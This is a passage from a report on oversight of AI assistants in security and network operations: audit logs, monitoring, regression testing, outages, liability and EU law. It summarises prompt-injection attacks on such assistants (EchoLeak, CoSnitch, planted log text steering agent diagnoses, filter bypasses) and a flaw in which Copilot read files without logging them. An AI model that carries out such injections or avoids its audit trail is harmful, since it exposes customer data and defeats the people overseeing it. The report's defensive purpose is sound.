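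*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends regular practice without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. A security operations center could have each analyst work one shift in ten without the assistant and compare the results over time. Those shifts would be slower, but they would also prepare staff for an outage of the assistant.

Unaided analysts also make many mistakes, which is a fair point in defense of these assistants. In Bono's trial, they missed 17% to 18% of phishing emails and flagged 35% of the harmless ones. That was a short test, and analysts might do worse at the end of a night shift. *Advancing Autonomous Incident Response* (2025) cites an average of 4,484 alerts a day and nearly three hours of daily manual triage. If ten analysts each spent three hours on that many alerts, they would have about 24 seconds per alert. Without an assistant, many of those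 alerts might get no human attention.

A customer should therefore test how well its own staff review alerts with and without the assistant, under normal working conditions. It could give two groups of analysts the same alerts but only one group the assistant, include known attacks that the assistant has labelled harmless, and run part of the test late in a shift. If the assisted group finds more attacks overall but misses most of the mislabelled ones, the customer could keep the assistant for sorting the queue and hide its "harmless" labels until analysts have recorded their own judgments.

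## Recording what the assistant does and noticing when it changes or fails

Some wrong actions will get past both the gates and the reviewers. Staff may discover them weeks later and have to work out what happened from whatever the assistant recorded at the time.

### What an investigator needs

Suppose someone notices in May that guests in the Leeds office can reach the door-access system, and the firewall's history shows that the assistant's account loosened a rule in March. The investigator needs to know who asked for the change and which identity the assistant used to make it, because the two can differ. Knowing what the assistant retrieved and which version of the model produced the response helps to distinguish a tainted log from a clean one that the model misinterpreted. The function calls show what the assistant did, which may differ from what it reported to the engineer. The investigator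 also needs to know who approved the change and what the approval screen displayed. Copies of the rule from before and after show what changed on the firewall.

The evidence trace covers only what the assistant retrieved and which functions it called. Bilal and colleagues want reviewers to use it to judge whether the queries could distinguish between the possible causes. For that, the trace has to preserve the order of events, even when an assistant makes several calls in one second. One add-on for Splunk, according to its documentation, gives every event in its assistant's log a number that increases through the session, so the order is clear even if two events have the same timestamp.

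### What the products record

Microsoft sends Security Copilot's records to its compliance product, Purview. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, records the actions of its Bits agents in a log called Audit Trail. The table compares the fields each company describes.

| What the investigator needs | Security Copilot | Datadog's Bits agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The user, with the time and place | The user the agent acted for, if any |
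| Identity | The agent's name, ID and version | The agent, named as the actor |
| What it retrieved | Each resource, and whether access succeeded | Tool calls in investigations that a user started |
| Model version | The model's name, version and provider | No field described |
| Functions called | The plugins enabled | The same tool calls |
| Who approved | No field among the common ones listed | "Interactive" mode means a user was present and approved |
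| What changed | Whether the assistant read, created or modified a resource | Old and new values for many settings |

Customers may have no audit records for Security Copilot even when their organisation has auditing on. In its instructions for Security Copilot, Microsoft says an administrator must also allow Purview to store the product's records, either at first use or later in the owner settings. Customers should check this setting, because Microsoft's general page on Copilot auditing says they need no extra steps once auditing is on.

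Even when logging is on, the ordinary audit log does not include the text of questions and answers. That text goes to a separate Purview tool, which needs its own policies and permissions. Without that tool, an investigator can see that an analyst asked something at 14:05 and which records the assistant opened, but not what the analyst asked. Purview keeps audit logs for 180 days by default. If nobody had noticed the Leeds rule for seven months, the record would have expired unless the customer had extended the retention period.

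Datadog is still extending its coverage, which depends on the agent and on where the engineer typed the request. *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* explains that actions from the full Bits Chat page name the user who requested them, but actions from the smaller chat panel do not yet. Actions by agents that customers build with Datadog's own tool don't name the user either. Audit Trail can't tell another company's agent from ordinary use of an access key.

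Investigators can also miss events that Audit Trail did record. When a Bits agent acts for an engineer, Audit Trail puts the agent's details in the user field and the engineer's details in another field. Searching the user field for the engineer's ID returns only what the engineer did directly, so investigators have to search both fields to find the agent's actions too.

Grafana Labs' *Introduction to Grafana Assistant* states that every action passes through the product's existing auditing, but the company's *Audit a Grafana instance* states that only requests to Grafana's programming interface create an audit log entry. The log should therefore show when the assistant deletes a dashboard, but presumably not the assistant's written explanation of an outage.

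### The files missing from Copilot's log

A log can also omit an event it should contain. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing a feature that relied on the audit log of the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. He noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file but the log didn't show it.

In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Korman describes how Copilot could summarize a file without the audit log naming it. When a user asked Copilot to summarize a file, the log normally listed that file. When Korman asked Copilot not to link to the file, he still got the summary, but the log entry named no file. This worked on any file, including ones he had never opened through Copilot.

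When Copilot reads a file for someone, the audit log shows only the Copilot entry and not an ordinary file access by that person, so no other entry identified the file when the Copilot entry left it out. An employee about to join a competitor could have had Copilot summarise confidential plans without leaving a record of which ones.

Korman's results suggest that the log listed the files an answer referred to rather than the files the software had opened. If so, the wording of a question could determine what the log contained. In a safer design, the software that fetches the data would write the log entry, regardless of what the model does with the data.

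Korman reported the flaw on 4 July, and Microsoft told him on 2 August that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical", and declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. In the reply Korman quotes, Microsoft said it gives CVE numbers to fixes when "customers need to take action to stay protected", and this fix would install automatically. Korman says Microsoft told him in a call on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers.

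Microsoft's reasoning is sound for patching, because customers had nothing to install, but it does not apply to the logs they already had. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier, so the logs may have been incomplete for at least that long. A company that had relied on them to clear an employee of copying files had good reason to check again, but Microsoft sent no notice telling it to do so.

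Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a single independent test after the fix, using one wording. The request told Copilot not to link to the file or cite it, and this time the audit record listed the files. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classed the flaw as an AI incident and noted that nobody had reported direct harm. Victims would have struggled to report any, because the missing entries were the evidence they needed.

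Korman's account is about the office assistant, but Security Copilot's records go into the same audit system. Customers can test any assistant in the same way. An employee creates a harmless test record and asks the assistant about it three times: once normally, once with an instruction not to cite it, and once as a yes-or-no question. The log should show that the assistant accessed the record each time.

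### Watching the assistant as it works

Software can also check log entries as they arrive, which may catch misuse before it causes much damage. Microsoft offers a connector that sends Security Copilot's audit records to Sentinel, its SIEM, with rules that alert staff to unusual events.

An unusual query might be a request at 2 a.m. for every device with an unpatched vulnerability, from someone who has never asked for such a list. Access outside a person's normal work is another warning sign. If an analyst who handles phishing reports starts reading router configurations through the assistant, someone should ask why, even if the permissions allow it. Agents that run without a user, such as Datadog's Bits Security Analyst, have to be compared with their own past behaviour.

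Repeated failed actions may mean that an intruder is testing what a stolen account can reach, or that an assistant is trying to get around a refusal. They may also come from an expired permission, which needs attention too because the assistant could be answering questions without part of its data. Customers can look for these failures in Microsoft's records, which show whether each access succeeded and can include the policy that blocked it.

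The same records include flags for suspected attempts to manipulate the assistant, such as instructions hidden in a resource it read. These flags are useful, but the lack of one is weak evidence that no attempt was made. In the LogJack tests, commercial filters caught almost none of the instructions planted in logs.

Monitoring also produces false alarms. If 150 staff each ask 20 questions a day and a rule flags 1% of them, someone has 30 more alerts to read each day. Requiring two signs together, such as an unusual query and a failed access, would reduce that number but miss a careful intruder who triggers only one.

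Customers should not let the assistant triage alerts about itself. Logs of its activity can contain text that an attacker planted, and if those logs go to the SIEM, the assistant may read that text again. Staff should also get an alert whenever someone turns off logging, because an intruder with an administrator's account could do that before doing anything else.

### The cost of full records, and the secrets in them

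A full record stores what each function call returned as well as the call itself. If an investigation makes 20 calls that each return 100 kilobytes, 500 investigations a day produce

$$20 \times 100\ \text{kB} \times 500 = 1\ \text{GB}$$

That much disk space is cheap, but storing the logs can be expensive in products that charge by volume. Microsoft includes audit records for its own assistants in its standard auditing service, but charges for other companies' AI applications by the number of records.

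Storing only the calls would save space, but investigators might not be able to repeat them because telemetry expires, as Datadog found when it tried to rerun old investigations. A record that the assistant requested "packet loss, Leeds circuit, last 24 hours" is of limited use once the measurements have expired. One compromise is to keep full results for any investigation that led to a change or closed a serious alert, and keep only the calls for routine lookups.

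Full records are also valuable to attackers because they contain device configurations, lists of weaknesses and any passwords that engineers pasted into a question, much like the transcripts that attackers took in the Notion case. Microsoft helps limit this risk by separating question text from the ordinary audit log, so a customer can let many people see that a conversation took place but only a few read it.

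The separation also creates more copies to protect. When a customer turns on logging, Purview copies and stores Security Copilot's answers, so deleting a session in Security Copilot may leave its text in Purview. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Office 365 for IT Pros found further records in the user's mailbox. These records listed the files Copilot had accessed and contained the conversation in Base64, an encoding anyone can reverse.

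Old records can also cause problems in a lawsuit. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if records show which files Copilot opened for a user, the other side could demand those files as potentially relevant, even if Copilot opened them only briefly during a search. A short retention period reduces this risk, but a loosened firewall rule can go unnoticed for more than 180 days, so it makes sense to keep records of changes longer than records of questions.

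### When the vendor changes the model

An assistant's behavior can change from one day to the next even when the customer has changed nothing. The vendor may have moved to a new model, rewritten the assistant's standing instructions or changed which data it fetches first, with no visible change in the chat window.

In *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, Barton describes a feature that Datadog added to its Bits investigation agent before customers could use it. The feature gave the agent the name of the affected service at the start of an investigation. It worked in a handful of internal tests, but in other investigations it pulled in irrelevant data and made the diagnoses worse, without causing a crash or a failed test. When Datadog tried a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, some types of investigation improved and others got worse, though Barton doesn't say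 by how much.

Customers can detect a change to the assistant earliest by checking version fields. Microsoft's audit records can include the model's name and version and the agent's version, so a daily search for new values should quickly reveal a replacement. New instructions for the same model might not change any of these fields. To notice those, a customer has to do regression testing, which means asking the assistant questions with known answers and checking whether its replies get worse.

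Each test case in Datadog's system contains the confirmed root cause, which the agent doesn't see, and a snapshot of the data that was available at the time. The early snapshots covered only data related to the cause, and the agent scored better on them than in real investigations. When the team added unrelated services and background errors, the pass rate fell by about 11%. The team also had to discard many old cases because their telemetry had expired. Customers who build their own tests should likewise save the irrelevant logs along with the relevant ones before they expire.

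Datadog runs the full set of test cases every week. One new way of choosing tools did well on a small subset, but the full run showed that it made performance worse. A weakness of the system is that Bits uses customer feedback to help write the answers it is graded against. People review the answers with low confidence scores, but if Bits is confident and wrong about an incident, it could score well by repeating the mistake.

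A customer could start with a test set of 40 past incidents whose causes staff have confirmed. Some should be harmless alerts, and some should have missing data. A few should contain planted text or ask for something the assistant must refuse, since an update can make an assistant better at diagnosis but worse at resisting attacks. Staff write down the correct answers first, then run the set several times to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

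After an update, staff should compare the results case by case. Let $n$ be the number of cases whose result changed, and $b$ the smaller of the number that got better and the number that got worse. If the update made no real difference, a changed case is equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven is

$$P = 2\sum_{i=0}^{b}\binom{n}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

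for any uneven split. If 8 cases got worse and 4 got better, $P$ is about 39%, so chance could easily explain the difference. If 10 got worse and 1 got better, it is about 1.2%, and the assistant has probably deteriorated. Staff should also look at which cases changed. One attack that the assistant now closes as harmless may matter more than five slower diagnoses.

Many customers won't be able to load old telemetry into a finished product. Instead, they can connect a spare switch and access point as a test site and break it on purpose, for example by assigning a port to the wrong VLAN. They can also ask the assistant a few fixed questions every day, such as which switches rebooted yesterday, and have a script compare the replies with the devices' own records. These questions won't test difficult diagnoses, but they take little effort and can reveal a sudden failure within a day.

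A regression test is most useful before an update to the assistant reaches the live network. Customers should ask the vendor how much notice it gives of a new model, whether they can try the model first, how long they can stay on the old one, and whether the notice also covers new instructions for the model. Cisco Meraki, for example, publishes dated updates for its assistant, but an announcement doesn't by itself let a customer postpone an update. A customer who can't postpone an update can still withdraw the assistant's permission to make changes until it passes the tests again.

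### When the assistant is unavailable

An outage can make the assistant unavailable just when staff want its help with repairs. If an office in Leeds loses its only internet circuit, an engineer there can't open a cloud dashboard to ask the assistant why. A colleague elsewhere can ask, but the assistant will have no new data from Leeds.

On 29 October 2025, a fault in Azure Front Door, which carries traffic to many of Microsoft's cloud services, caused an outage that lasted more than eight hours. The Stack reports that Microsoft blamed an inadvertent configuration change. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* lists the Azure management portal, parts of the Entra sign-in service, Purview and Security Copilot among the services affected. Administrators who had trouble reaching the portal could therefore also have had trouble with Security Copilot and with Purview, which stores the assistant's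 audit records.

Azure Front Door had also failed on 9 October. ThousandEyes (2025) detected packet loss in Microsoft's network that blocked connections to services behind Front Door, which include the cloud management portals. Most of the affected users were outside the United States.

The October 29 outage caused delays and timeouts as well as errors. A partial failure can be more misleading than a complete one because, if one of an assistant's queries times out, the model may diagnose the fault from the remaining data without mentioning that some is missing. The trace should include failed calls, and the answer should list them.

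An outage at the model provider leaves the customer's network and dashboards working but can stop the assistant. Grafana Assistant, for example, sends its requests through Grafana Cloud to an outside provider, as Grafana Labs explains. If an assistant needs three services that each work 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently, it is available for

$$0.999^3 \approx 99.7\%$$

of the time. That is about 26 hours of downtime a year, compared with about 9 for a single service. A vendor can reduce this by keeping a second provider ready, but the backup model may diagnose faults differently, so the regression test should cover both.

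Customers are most likely to reach their usage limits during a major incident, when everyone is asking questions. Microsoft sells Security Copilot capacity in units that refresh on the hour, and unused units expire. If a customer with three units uses them all by 9:20, Microsoft blocks further requests until 10:00 unless the customer has another source of capacity. Analysts get a warning as they approach the limit, and Microsoft's *Manage security compute unit usage in Security Copilot* advises them to contact whoever controls the capacity or ask fewer questions. Customers can prepare by adding overage capacity, which supplies extra units once those bought in advance run out.

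Grafana's limits are monthly, so a team that reaches one on the 20th could be without the assistant for ten days unless an administrator raises the limit. Grafana Labs' *Manage Grafana Assistant pricing, usage, and limits* also describes investigations that alerts start automatically. These draw on a shared pool and count towards the limit for the whole installation. A surge of alerts could therefore use up the allowance that engineers need, and an attacker could cause one by sending requests that fail. A separate, lower limit on automatic investigations would keep some of the allowance for engineers.

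Grafana Labs recommends preparing for this before an incident by creating a team with a higher limit for each member. When something breaks, an administrator adds the responders to that team. The higher limit doesn't reserve capacity, and it doesn't help if the whole installation has reached its limit. The change can take time to apply, and somebody has to reverse it afterwards.

Security teams also need a plan for work that the assistant normally does unprompted. The hypothetical SOC described earlier receives 10,000 alerts a day, so an eight-hour outage would leave about 3,300 unread, which would take 55 hours to read at one minute each. The alerts should stay open, and ordinary rules should put the most serious first, such as those about administrators' accounts or important servers. When the assistant returns, the backlog could immediately exhaust its usage limit, so staff should release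 the alerts in batches.

For network faults, the fallback is for engineers to do the work themselves. They need the backup connection described earlier, which must work without the usual sign-in service, and runbooks stored outside the affected network. They also need practice, so every few months a company could switch off the assistant for an afternoon, disconnect the main circuit at a test site, and have the engineers restore it using only what would be available in a real outage.

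## How responsibility is divided

A wrong change to a customer's network can involve mistakes by the model provider, the vendor and the customer. Suppose an assistant writes a firewall rule to let guests print, and the rule also exposes the door-access system. The provider's model drafted a bad rule, the vendor's software had no check that caught it, the customer had never written down that guests must not reach that system, and an engineer applied the rule. Any of them could have prevented the exposure, but the customer suffers the consequences.

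### What each party controls

| Party | Safeguards only it can apply | What it relies on and can't easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training the model to resist planted instructions, limiting what its own servers keep | Which functions the vendor connects, and whether the vendor marks log text as untrusted |
| Vendor | The list of functions, the product's built-in gates, the contents of the audit log, fixes to the product | The provider's training and record-keeping, and the permissions each customer has set |
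| Customer | Permissions, approval rules, separate backups, a second connection to each site | Nearly everything the other two do |

A vendor can test a model's answers, but it usually has to trust what the provider says about how data is handled. Notion found this out when attackers stole transcripts that Fireworks had agreed not to keep. Customers, who are even further from the provider, can run the checks described earlier, but an assistant that passes may fail after the next update.

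The division of responsibility also affects where people report flaws. Microsoft asks researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. But if an assistant treats a planted log line as true, the fault may be in the model, in how the vendor presented the log to it, or in both, and an outside researcher may not be able to tell which. When one company supplies both the product and the model, as Google does with Gemini Cloud Assist, researchers have only one company to report to.

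### What the contracts promise

Vendors' manuals, including Cisco's, leave the final check to the customer. If an engineer approves a workflow that reboots devices in the wrong office, the vendor can cite the manual to argue that the customer should have caught the error.

Responsibility is less clear for actions that run without approval, such as a port reset by Marvis or an alert closed by a Microsoft triage agent. An administrator who switched the feature on arguably accepted its mistakes in advance. But two kinds of Marvis port reset are on by default, so the customer may never have chosen to use them.

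The contract determines who pays. Microsoft's standard customer agreement has long limited its liability for a subscription to what the customer paid for it in the 12 months before the incident. It also excludes lost profits and business interruption, which are the main costs of a network outage. Suppose a retailer pays £60,000 a year for an assistant, and a wrong change costs the retailer £2 million. Under such a cap, it could recover at most 3% of the loss, and possibly nothing for the missed sales. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

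Model providers' contracts also divide responsibility. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms required a business customer to judge whether an output suited its purpose and whether a person should review it. If a vendor buys Claude directly from Anthropic to run its assistant, that customer is the vendor. The organisation whose network goes down then has no contract with Anthropic and has to claim against the vendor, subject to whatever liability cap the vendor has set.

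An advertised accuracy figure does not guarantee performance unless the contract includes it. Few vendors are likely to promise a rate of correct diagnoses, because results depend heavily on the customer's telemetry. Customers may have more success asking the vendor to commit to actions it fully controls, such as keeping evidence after an incident, limiting data retention and giving notice of model changes.

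### How researchers report flaws and vendors fix them

A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it privately, waits for a fix and then publishes. When customers run the software themselves, the vendor has to tell them about the fix so that they can install it. But if an assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can quickly fix it for everyone without announcing it.

The security company Aim found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that let an attacker use an email to make Copilot leak data without the recipient clicking anything. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and discovered further problems in May, and that Aim withheld its research until the repair was complete. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a public CVE number even though customers had nothing to install. It rated another flaw, which left files out of Copilot's audit log, one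 step less severe and gave it no CVE number. A short list of published flaws is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has had few flaws.

Customers can be exposed to a security flaw for a long time without knowing it. *Copilot Exposed Its Own Vulnerabilities When Prompted* (Alger, 2026) describes CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot that let an attacker steal data after one click. Varonis researchers reported it in December 2025, and the patches came out about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. There was no evidence of its use in a real attack.

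Even when the vendor announces a fix, customers may not learn what it changed. In an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, researchers describe a flaw in agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two months, but did not explain how. The researchers' tests suggested Microsoft had mainly added a filter that recognised their malicious text. If so, an attacker might get past the filter with different wording, and a customer who repeated the published attack would wrongly conclude the problem was gone.

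Vendors and researchers also disagree about which flaws deserve a fix. Microsoft's reward programme for AI flaws excludes prompt injection that affects no one's security but the attacker's, and attempts to leak the assistant's standing instructions. It also excludes types of flaw for which Microsoft is already investigating broad mitigations.

The security blog HackingPassion reports that the engineer John Russell sent Microsoft four findings about Copilot, including a leak of its standing instructions, a way around its limits on file uploads, and commands that ran inside its isolated environment. Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". The security company TecnetOne says the dispute is over whether such behaviour is a threat or a known limitation of language models.

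There is a good case for Microsoft's position. Someone who tricks an assistant into revealing its standing instructions hasn't obtained another person's data, and almost any model will produce odd output if a user tries hard enough. A reward programme that paid for every example would receive more reports than it could handle. Microsoft does take indirect prompt injection seriously, and Microsoft (2025) describes it as challenging to mitigate and lists theft of users' data among its most widely demonstrated effects.

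The researchers argue that small leaks help attackers find serious flaws. The Varonis team found CoSnitch by asking Copilot how it handled links and pages with prefilled text. Copilot kept explaining why an attack would fail, and each explanation narrowed the team's search. Lior Adar of Varonis told Alger that organisations should assume attackers will break the boundary between legitimate and injected prompts, "because we keep breaking it". Aim's Gruss told Fortune that EchoLeak came from a basic design problem that could affect other companies' agents, and compared it with flaws that had caused decades of trouble in older software. If he is right, no company has a duty to fix the problem as long as it is called a limitation.

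Other vendors differ in how much responsibility they accept. Google excludes bypasses of its Model Armor filter from its reward programme. ServiceNow called the recruitment of agents in Now Assist intended behaviour. Grafana Labs patched GrafanaGhost but disputes how serious it was.

Whether anyone other than the attacker was harmed is a sensible test, but it is harder to apply to security operations. An attacker might plant a note that makes an assistant call an attack harmless. Planting the note doesn't steal anything by itself and may leave every permission intact, but the customer is worse off because an intruder goes unnoticed. Customers should ask vendors whether they would treat that as a vulnerability.

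### EU law in December 2026

EU law applies to the company with the Leeds office only through its business in the EU, such as a branch in Dublin. The table shows the main ways three laws divide responsibility.

| Law | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules for critical infrastructure | The assistant is a safety component in infrastructure run by a designated critical entity | It only sorts tickets, tunes performance, answers questions or monitors for cyberattacks |
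| NIS2, on cybersecurity | The customer is in a covered sector, or the vendor is itself a covered company | Neither company is covered |
| DORA, on financial firms' technology | A bank, insurer or other covered financial firm uses the assistant | The customer is not a covered financial firm |

#### The AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, which for these products is usually the vendor, and the customer is the "deployer". Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have separate duties as providers of general-purpose models, including technical documentation. Those duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

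Among permitted systems, the strictest rules apply to those classed as high-risk. These include safety components in "critical digital infrastructure", which covers businesses such as data centres, cloud services and public telecoms networks. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* identifies three conditions in the Commission's draft guidelines, all of which must be met. The system must be intended as a safety component, its use must concern the management and operation of the infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be an officially designated critical entity. A retailer's office network would fail the last condition.

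Most assistants would also fail the first. The European Commission gives a fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre as an example of a high-risk system. The Commission does not attribute a direct safety function to systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network, predict its load or help staff use a maintenance guide. Networking assistants do much the same tasks. The draft also leaves out systems used solely for cybersecurity, which should exclude most SOC assistants.

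The word "solely" could matter for Cisco's AI Canvas, which combines security with network management. Two electricity grid products with similar dashboards could also be classified differently. McCann FitzGerald lists anomaly detection for monitoring grid stability or shutdown procedures as high-risk, but the European Commission sees no direct safety function in a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage and leaves the response to its staff.

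Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act in July, systems used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation or automation are not safety components, but a system whose failure "would endanger health and safety" is one. An assistant that only explains why the office Wi-Fi is slow is clearly not a safety component, but one that could reconfigure routers carrying emergency calls might well be, however the vendor describes it.

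Legal 500 points out that, under the draft, a person's involvement in decisions does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk, so customers can't avoid that classification just by adding human approval. A disclaimer doesn't avoid it either if the vendor's marketing promotes high-risk uses. A vendor that sells full autonomy but rules out critical uses in the small print may therefore not be protected.

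The vendor may not know that its product is used in a high-risk setting. McCann FitzGerald explains that a customer does not have to tell its suppliers that it is a critical entity, and can instead require high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents. If the customer does neither, the vendor has no reason to prepare for those requirements.

For these infrastructure systems, the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirmed both dates in December. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Vendors update assistants constantly, so someone will have to decide whether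 a new underlying model counts as a significant design change.

When the rules apply, the customer must keep the system's logs for at least six months, so Purview's default of 180 days is slightly too short. The vendor must have a written agreement with its model provider covering the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply. Legal 500 puts the maximum fine for breaching these supply-chain duties at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

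A customer can also take on the vendor's duties by turning an ordinary assistant into a high-risk system. The original vendor must then supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, however, the vendor is exempt if it clearly specified that its product was not to be changed into a high-risk system. Customers running critical infrastructure should check whether the vendor has specified this before they connect an assistant to anything that protects people.

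Vendors and customers still have a few obligations for assistants outside the high-risk category. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they needn't guarantee any particular level. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system does not apply to internal assistants used by properly trained staff, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*.

Much of this could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission published the draft in May, before the Omnibus became law, and had not adopted a final version by 20 November. Technical standards are late too. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published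 standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are still in development.

#### NIS2 and DORA

NIS2 is an EU directive that requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure to manage their cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers. It mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations, and each member state applies it through its own law. It has no special category for AI assistants, but a covered hospital that uses one has to protect it along with its other systems.

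The directive may cover the vendor itself, as a cloud provider or as a company that manages other organisations' networks or security. McDermott's *New EU cybersecurity package* lists digital infrastructure, digital providers and managed service providers, including those that manage security, among the entities the directive covers. A company that only sells software for the customer to run may fall outside these groups.

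After a significant incident, a covered organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The deadlines are the same whether an intruder, an engineer or an AI assistant caused the disruption. If the evidence is on the vendor's servers, the customer needs the right to obtain it within hours.

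The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. For these firms, its rules on managing technology risk and reporting incidents generally replace those in NIS2. A financial firm remains fully responsible for its obligations when it buys technology services, so a bank can't excuse a failure to its regulator by blaming the assistant's vendor. The firm must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

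DORA also requires financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers to state where the supplier processes data and to oblige it to help during an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include rights to inspect the supplier and an exit plan. These extra terms would probably apply to an assistant that can reconfigure the routers behind a bank's payment system, but probably not to one that only searches product manuals. Other customers have no legal right to any of these terms, but they can ask for them, and a vendor that sells to banks will already have drafted them.

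The EU is considering simpler rules. Inside Privacy describes November 2025 proposals for a single framework for reporting cyber incidents, and further changes to NIS2 proposed in January 2026. heise's *Cybersecurity* notes that the January proposal would not change the position of managed service providers, cloud services and data centres. The Council of the EU has since agreed its position on simpler reporting, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), but the existing duties apply until the changes become law.

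### Government guidance on agents and prompt injection

Security agencies have been more direct than most vendors about what filters can't do. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, because a language model has no firm internal boundary between instructions and data. It advised designers to assume that some attacks will work and to limit the damage with ordinary software. In particular, a model that reads text from outsiders should not have access to privileged tools. A SOC assistant that reads phishing emails and can disable accounts goes against that advice unless a control separates the two functions.

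The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. They advised against letting language models make safety decisions and called for human oversight and systems that fail safely. The guidance is relevant to customers whose assistant can reach a factory or a building's door controls, but it does not cover ordinary office networks.

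NIST, the US standards institute, has shown that testing with a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. In January 2025, its AI safety team tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of attempts, while the strongest new attack the team developed for that model succeeded in 81%. Newer models resist better, but a vendor that reports a low success rate for attacks should still say whether the testers could adapt them to the product.

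None of this guidance is binding on an ordinary business, and none of it certifies a product.

### Questions for a vendor

A vendor may answer a buyer's questions with an agent card, a document that describes what an assistant may do and which controls apply. Bilal and colleagues caution that the card can record these obligations but does not enforce them. The last column of the table therefore lists test results, demonstrations or contract terms that a buyer can request.

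| Question | Failure behind it | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How many real attacks does the assistant close as harmless? | Closing every alert scored 99.8% in the invented SOC | Missed attacks and false alarms, counted on a realistic mix of alerts |
| How often does it misdiagnose faults on networks like ours? | Methods that did well on other systems did worse on a new one | A trial on our own past incidents |
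| Can text from outsiders reach the model through logs? | Agents recommended the attacker's repair in 90% of trials | Tests by outsiders who could adapt their attacks |
| Whose permissions does each agent and connector use? | Now Assist agents copied a confidential ticket for a low-level user | A live test from a junior account |
| Which actions run without approval by default? | Some Marvis port resets are on from the start | The default settings of a new installation |
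| What stops a valid command that breaks our policy? | The guest Wi-Fi rule that exposed the door system | A gate rejecting that rule in a demonstration |
| Can you undo a change after the site loses its connection? | Microsoft's automatic rollback failed in 2020 | A reversal on a test site with the main circuit unplugged |
| Do reviewers catch errors on your approval screen? | Analysts missed 46% of attacks labelled harmless | A trial with planted errors |
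| Does the log list everything the assistant opened? | Copilot summarised files that its log did not name | The same request with and without an instruction not to cite the file |
| Which companies receive our questions, and what do they keep? | Fireworks kept transcripts it had agreed not to keep | A list of suppliers and an independent check of deletion |
| How much notice do you give before changing the model? | A new feature worsened Datadog's diagnoses without causing an error | A notice period in the contract and access to the new version for testing |
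| Will you tell us about flaws you fix on your own servers? | Microsoft sent no notice about the gaps in Copilot's log | A duty to notify in the contract and a dated list of past fixes |
| What still works when the model provider is down? | One Azure fault affected both Security Copilot and its audit store | A demonstration with the provider disconnected |

Few vendors will have all of this evidence, and a small customer may not be able to insist on it. But the customer can still decide how much the assistant is allowed to do based on what the vendor can show. For example, if the vendor can't demonstrate that changes can be blocked or reversed, the customer can restrict the assistant to reading data and proposing changes.
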